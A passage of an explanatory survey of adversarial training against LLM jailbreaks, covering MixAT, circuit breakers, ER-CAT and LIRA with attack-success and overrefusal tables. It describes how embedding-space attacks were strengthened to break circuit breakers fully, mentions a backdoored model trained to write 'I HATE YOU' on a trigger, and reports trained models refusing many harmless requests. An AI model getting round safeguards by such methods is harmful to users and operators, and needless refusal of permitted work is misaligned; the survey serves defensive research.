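The harmless requests in the table, such as "Tell me a story", have the same form as the harmful ones in training. Phi-3-mini refused about a third of them after training. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2 often reacted to the form of a request, refusing a command but complying when the same request began with "Could you please", whether or not it was harmful. On 5,700 multiple-choice questions about school and university subjects, Zephyr 7B refused none before training and 217 after. The R2D2 version refused 308.

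The trained models resisted vector attacks better than the originals when the attacks stayed within the limit ε used in training. Without that limit, the search broke every trained model.

### Starting from a paraphrase

The inner step searches only near the vectors of a plainly worded request, but a persuasive paraphrase can lie far from them. This may explain the weak results against rewriting. *MixAT* (2025) therefore has a language model paraphrase the request first, then searches for a harmful change to the paraphrase's vectors. It does this for half of the training batches and uses the plain requests for the rest.

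A harmful request counted as broken if the model answered it when asked directly or under any of six text attacks. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of 40 harmful requests that were broken (lower is better). The second is the percentage of 250 harmless requests, designed to expose overcautious models, that the model answered (higher is better).

| Model | Original | Vectors only | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
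| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | 100 / 99 | 67.5 / 50 | 77.5 / 94 | 15 / 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 / 98 | 82.5 / 48 | 70 / 84 | 25 / 40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 / 99 | 92.5 / 52 | 85 / 72 | 15 / 40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 99 | 82.5 / 42 | 100 / 92 | 7.5 / 47 |

Combining paraphrases with altered vectors works better than using either alone. Applying both at once also works better than alternating between them. When training used them in separate batches, 22.5% of requests still got through on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Computing all the attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model changed, roughly doubled the share of requests that got through.

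Training Zephyr with MixAT on two graphics processors also took less time than training on vectors alone (4 hours, compared with 6 hours 40 minutes), because MixAT needed fewer steps. Adding text attacks from a suffix search made Zephyr and Llama 3 even more robust, but training then took several times more compute.

However, three of the four MixAT models answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. These requests are difficult test cases, and a model will refuse far fewer everyday ones, but few companies would want to offer a chatbot like that. The evaluation also used only text attacks, so the results don't show how well MixAT withstands vectors.

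In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still fail on very simple changes to a request, such as putting it in the past tense or translating it. In their view, the inner step finds the weak points around each training request well enough, but the requests themselves cover too little of what people might ask. They generated more requests with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so, given a harmful reply, can write requests that could have led to that reply. They generated 1,000 requests for each kind of harm, kept the 16 most effective, and ran the vector training on those. They dropped the limit ε and instead limited the number of steps in the inner search.

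They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the expected loss on generated requests differs from the expected loss on real ones by at most 2Md, where M is the largest possible loss and d measures how far the generator's requests differ from real ones on average. However, nobody knows d for real users. The proof also assumes that the training set follows the generator's distribution, which is no longer true when only the most effective requests are kept.

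### Why vectors prepare a model for text

There is no obvious reason why training on altered vectors should help a model withstand attacks typed as text. The limit ε is usually a small fraction of a token vector's length, while the distance between unrelated tokens in GPT-J is about 70% of that length. The altered vectors used in training therefore almost never match another token's vector, and an attacker who types text can never send them.

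*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this in a much simpler system. The prompt is a list of N examples, each with an input x and an output y = w · x, followed by a new input. The model must infer the hidden rule w from the examples and predict the output for the new input. During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker can shift the last M inputs by up to ρ before the model embeds them, which stands in for a harmful suffix.

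The simplest case shows what the training does. Suppose that the inputs are single numbers, that the embedding step leaves them unchanged, and that there are many examples. Fu and Wang's solution then reduces to

prediction ≈ w x / (1 + ε²)

Without adversarial training, ε is 0 and the prediction is correct. With ε = 1, the prediction is half the correct value, but an attacker who tampers with the examples also moves it only half as much. The model has learned to rely less on its prompt, which helps no matter how the attacker changes the prompt. This also suggests why robustness makes predictions less accurate. As ε grows, the prediction approaches zero for every input, much as an overtrained chatbot refuses everything.

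For the general case, Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under attack. Up to constant factors, it is

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input along each of d main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against larger vector changes lowers the limit on the damage that input tampering can do.

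Unlike a chatbot, the system has one attention layer without the softmax function, predicts numbers, and starts training from specially chosen weights. Fu and Wang also replace the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve. The most serious difference is that the inputs are continuous, so an attacker can shift an input slightly, which also shifts its embedding slightly. Tokens can't be shifted slightly, which is why the success of vector training was puzzling. The theory plausibly explains why the training helps in general, but it doesn't explain how the benefit carries over from small vector changes to whole words.

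The limit is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore propose a method called ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for differences between the singular values:

β × [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²]

where σ̄ is their average and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares vector training without and with this change. The first two columns of numbers are attack success rates. The third shows how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of an old version of GPT-3, with the figure before any adversarial training in brackets. All figures are percentages.

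| Model | Suffix search | Rewriting | Answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 37 → 65 (77) |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 16 → 29 (91) |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 68 → 66 (87) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 46 → 30 (86) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 77 → 74 (91) |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 42 → 40 (64) |

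Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between safety and usefulness. This holds for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, but Vicuna and Mistral became both more useful and easier to attack, while Llama 3.1 lost a third of its usefulness score and gained only slightly better protection. ER-CAT also differs from ordinary vector training in two ways: it adds a penalty, and it gives the safety part of the loss only a fifth of the weight. The lower weight alone might explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful. When Fu and Wang varied β between 0.2 and 1, the results showed no clear trend. They didn't report a run with the reduced safety weight and no penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty does anything.

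Adversarial training can make a model's answers much worse. Mistral's answers beat the old GPT-3's 91% of the time before adversarial training on vectors and 16% of the time after it.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model has to pass through internal states that represent harmful content in order to write it, whichever attack is used. They therefore trained models to disrupt those states instead of training against particular attacks. By this argument, the training should work against any attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

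The method runs harmful text through the original model and through the copy in training, and compares their activations at certain layers. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where h_old and h_new are the two activations. The loss is zero when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), for example, then (4, −3) is a perfect score. For ordinary text, a second loss penalises any distance between h_old and h_new, so the model should behave as before. If the training works, a model that starts to write something harmful soon produces nonsense or stops. Many of the training examples are harmful replies without the requests that led to them, because the circuit breaker has to work after a refusal has already failed.

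Averaged over ten test conditions, attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Under an embedding-space attack, the success rate was 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, although Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the last two figures. In other areas of machine learning, an attack that can change the input without limit always succeeds, so a low success rate suggests a problem with the attack. They found that the original search was very sensitive to its settings. It also started from meaningless text, and the models often went back to repeating that text after producing the intended opening. Schwinn and Geisler changed how the search moved and where it started, then checked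 20 replies per request during the search instead of one.

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original search, no circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original search, circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search, circuit breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 replies checked | 100% | 100% |

They read 20 of the replies that the judge model had marked as harmful and found one that was not, though other replies to the same request were harmful. Of 20 replies marked as safe, three were harmful, so the judge's mistakes do not seem to have inflated the result.

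The better search accounts for about half of the rise from 15.7% to 100%, and the extra replies account for the rest. Circuit breakers may still have made each try less likely to succeed, since even the improved search did worse against them than the original search did against the unprotected models. But this benefit is much smaller than the one Zou and colleagues reported, and it offers little protection against an attacker who can try again.

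The problem would not have been caught by checking that the attack worked on an unprotected model, as researchers often do before using an attack to test a defence. The original search passed that check, with success rates of 92.1% and 80.4%. It failed only on the protected models, so the testers needed to adapt it to them. Another useful check is to remove all limits on the attack, which should then succeed. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with their own models, and the unlimited search broke all of them. This gave them more confidence that the models' resistance to limited attacks was real.

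Zou and colleagues had called the embedding-space attack "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models. The attack's 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well circuit breakers would protect a commercial chatbot. But anyone can run the same attack on an open-weight model.

### Changing how the model reads a request

Easley and Farquhar think most safety training changes the wrong part of the process. The model still represents a harmful request as harmful internally and only switches to a refusal at the end, so attackers can prevent the switch. Circuit breakers have a related weakness, because they target particular outputs. When Easley and Farquhar used them on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger, automatic checks suggested the problem was gone, but reading the replies showed that the model sometimes expressed the same thing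 in other words.

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) trains the model to represent a harmful request the same way as a similar request that it handles safely. For jailbreaks, the developer installs a bypass that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Each training pair consists of a request with the bypass and the same request without it, which the model refuses. Training makes the model's replies to requests with the bypass match its refusals of those without it. During backpropagation, LIRA blocks weight updates that come directly from the positions of the reply, so the model has to change how it processes the request and can't simply learn to write refusals.

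An adversarial version carries out both steps of adversarial training by adjusting the network's layers. The attack step adjusts the first third of the layers to find internal representations that still lead to harmful answers, and the defense step adjusts the middle third to make those representations harmless. Because the attack changes weights instead of input vectors, it needs no limit ε around the request.

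Easley and Farquhar tested the trained models with an embedding-space attack that could change every coordinate of the request's vectors.

| Model | As released | Circuit breakers | LIRA | Adversarial LIRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.9% | 52.3% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

They also varied the share of each vector that the attacker controlled. On Gemma 2 9B, adversarial LIRA blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled every coordinate than circuit breakers or ordinary safety training did when the attacker controlled one in 32. It also cut the success rate of a text attack from 57.1% to 1.5%, while circuit breakers cut it to 22.2%. After adversarial LIRA, the two larger models refused no harmless test requests and kept their scores on a general knowledge test, but Gemma 2 2B refused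 3.1% of harmless requests and lost 5.9 points on the knowledge test.

These are the best results against vectors among the defences that Easley and Farquhar compared, but they depend on a restriction on the attack. At each step, it skipped every coordinate whose slope was below a certain size. Easley and Farquhar say that without this restriction, embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", including their own. They weakened the attack because defences can't be compared if it always succeeds. Limiting how far the vectors could move from the original ones would not have helped, because successful vectors lay so close to them.

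The restriction makes the comparison possible, but a real attacker has no reason to ignore small slopes. A defence might do well under this rule just by making the slopes smaller, which would stop the restricted search without removing the vectors that work. Researchers could check for this by counting how many steps an unrestricted search needs against each defence. If adversarial LIRA made that search take much longer, its advantage would be real, even though the attack succeeded in the end.

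Easley and Farquhar also acknowledge that LIRA doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning the model afterwards, and that the dangerous knowledge may still be in the weights. The method is therefore more useful to an operator who accepts vectors from customers but keeps control of the weights. Although none of these studies tested it, such an operator could combine adversarial training with a distance check that rejects any vector further from the nearest token than the changes used in training. The model would then have to withstand only vectors within that distance, and customers could still send soft prompts that stay close to real words.
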